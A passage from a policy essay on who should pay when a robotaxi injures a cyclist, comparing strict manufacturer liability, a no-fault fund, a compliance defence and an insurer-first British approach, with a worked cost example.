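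Roadside units should also keep a signed record of their own broadcasts for a few months. The record would reveal nothing about passing drivers, and it would let the city, the robotaxi company and the cyclist check whether the unit sent a green signal. Without it, they would have to rely on the log of the company, which is one of the defendants.

In California, she will have one more piece of evidence if police issue a notice of noncompliance because the robotaxi ran a red light. Sweat (2026), a claimants' lawyer, calls the notice "official evidence of fault" in *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles*. That seems too strong, because a notice records what an officer believed, and the company can dispute it.

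### Three ways to divide the cost

| Design | Supporters | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Strict manufacturer liability | David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, proposed it for driverless cars in 2014 | The manufacturer may pay for a city's mistake |
| No-fault fund | The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a system paid for by manufacturers in 2019 | A flat levy rewards careless companies |
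| Compliance defence | The Chamber's coalition supports a version that would bar punitive damages | Injured people may pay for a standard's gaps |

Strict liability would let the cyclist claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence or identifying a software error. It puts the cost on the company best able to change how the car responds to a doubtful message. But if manufacturers can't recover anything from the city, they may have their cars ignore roadside messages, which would defeat the purpose of building the equipment. Manufacturers therefore need a right to recover a fair share from whoever supplied the false information.

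A fund would pay injured people from a charge on every automated mile. If the industry drove a billion miles a year and caused 50 injuries costing $1 million each, the charge would be five cents a mile. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries similarly since 1988, using a tax on each dose. A fund is especially useful when nobody can establish which party made the error. To keep the fund from paying for the same mistakes every year, the charge should be higher for companies with more injuries per mile, and cities should contribute when their equipment is at fault.

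The compliance defence helps the cyclist least. Its supporters reasonably object to punitive damages, since a company that followed a detailed, current standard in good faith usually doesn't deserve punishment, but that doesn't justify refusing to pay her medical bills.

The British approach is probably the easiest for a new authority to start with, because vehicle insurers already exist and a fund would have to be created. The insurer would pay the cyclist $2 million, then seek $700,000 from the city and $400,000 from the supplier if a court divided the blame as the jury did. The authority could make this recovery possible by requiring cities that broadcast signal data to carry insurance, and by paying the premiums for those that keep their maps up to date. In a state like Texas, the legislature would also have to raise the cap for faulty broadcasts, or the insurer would bear the $450,000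 loss instead of the cyclist.
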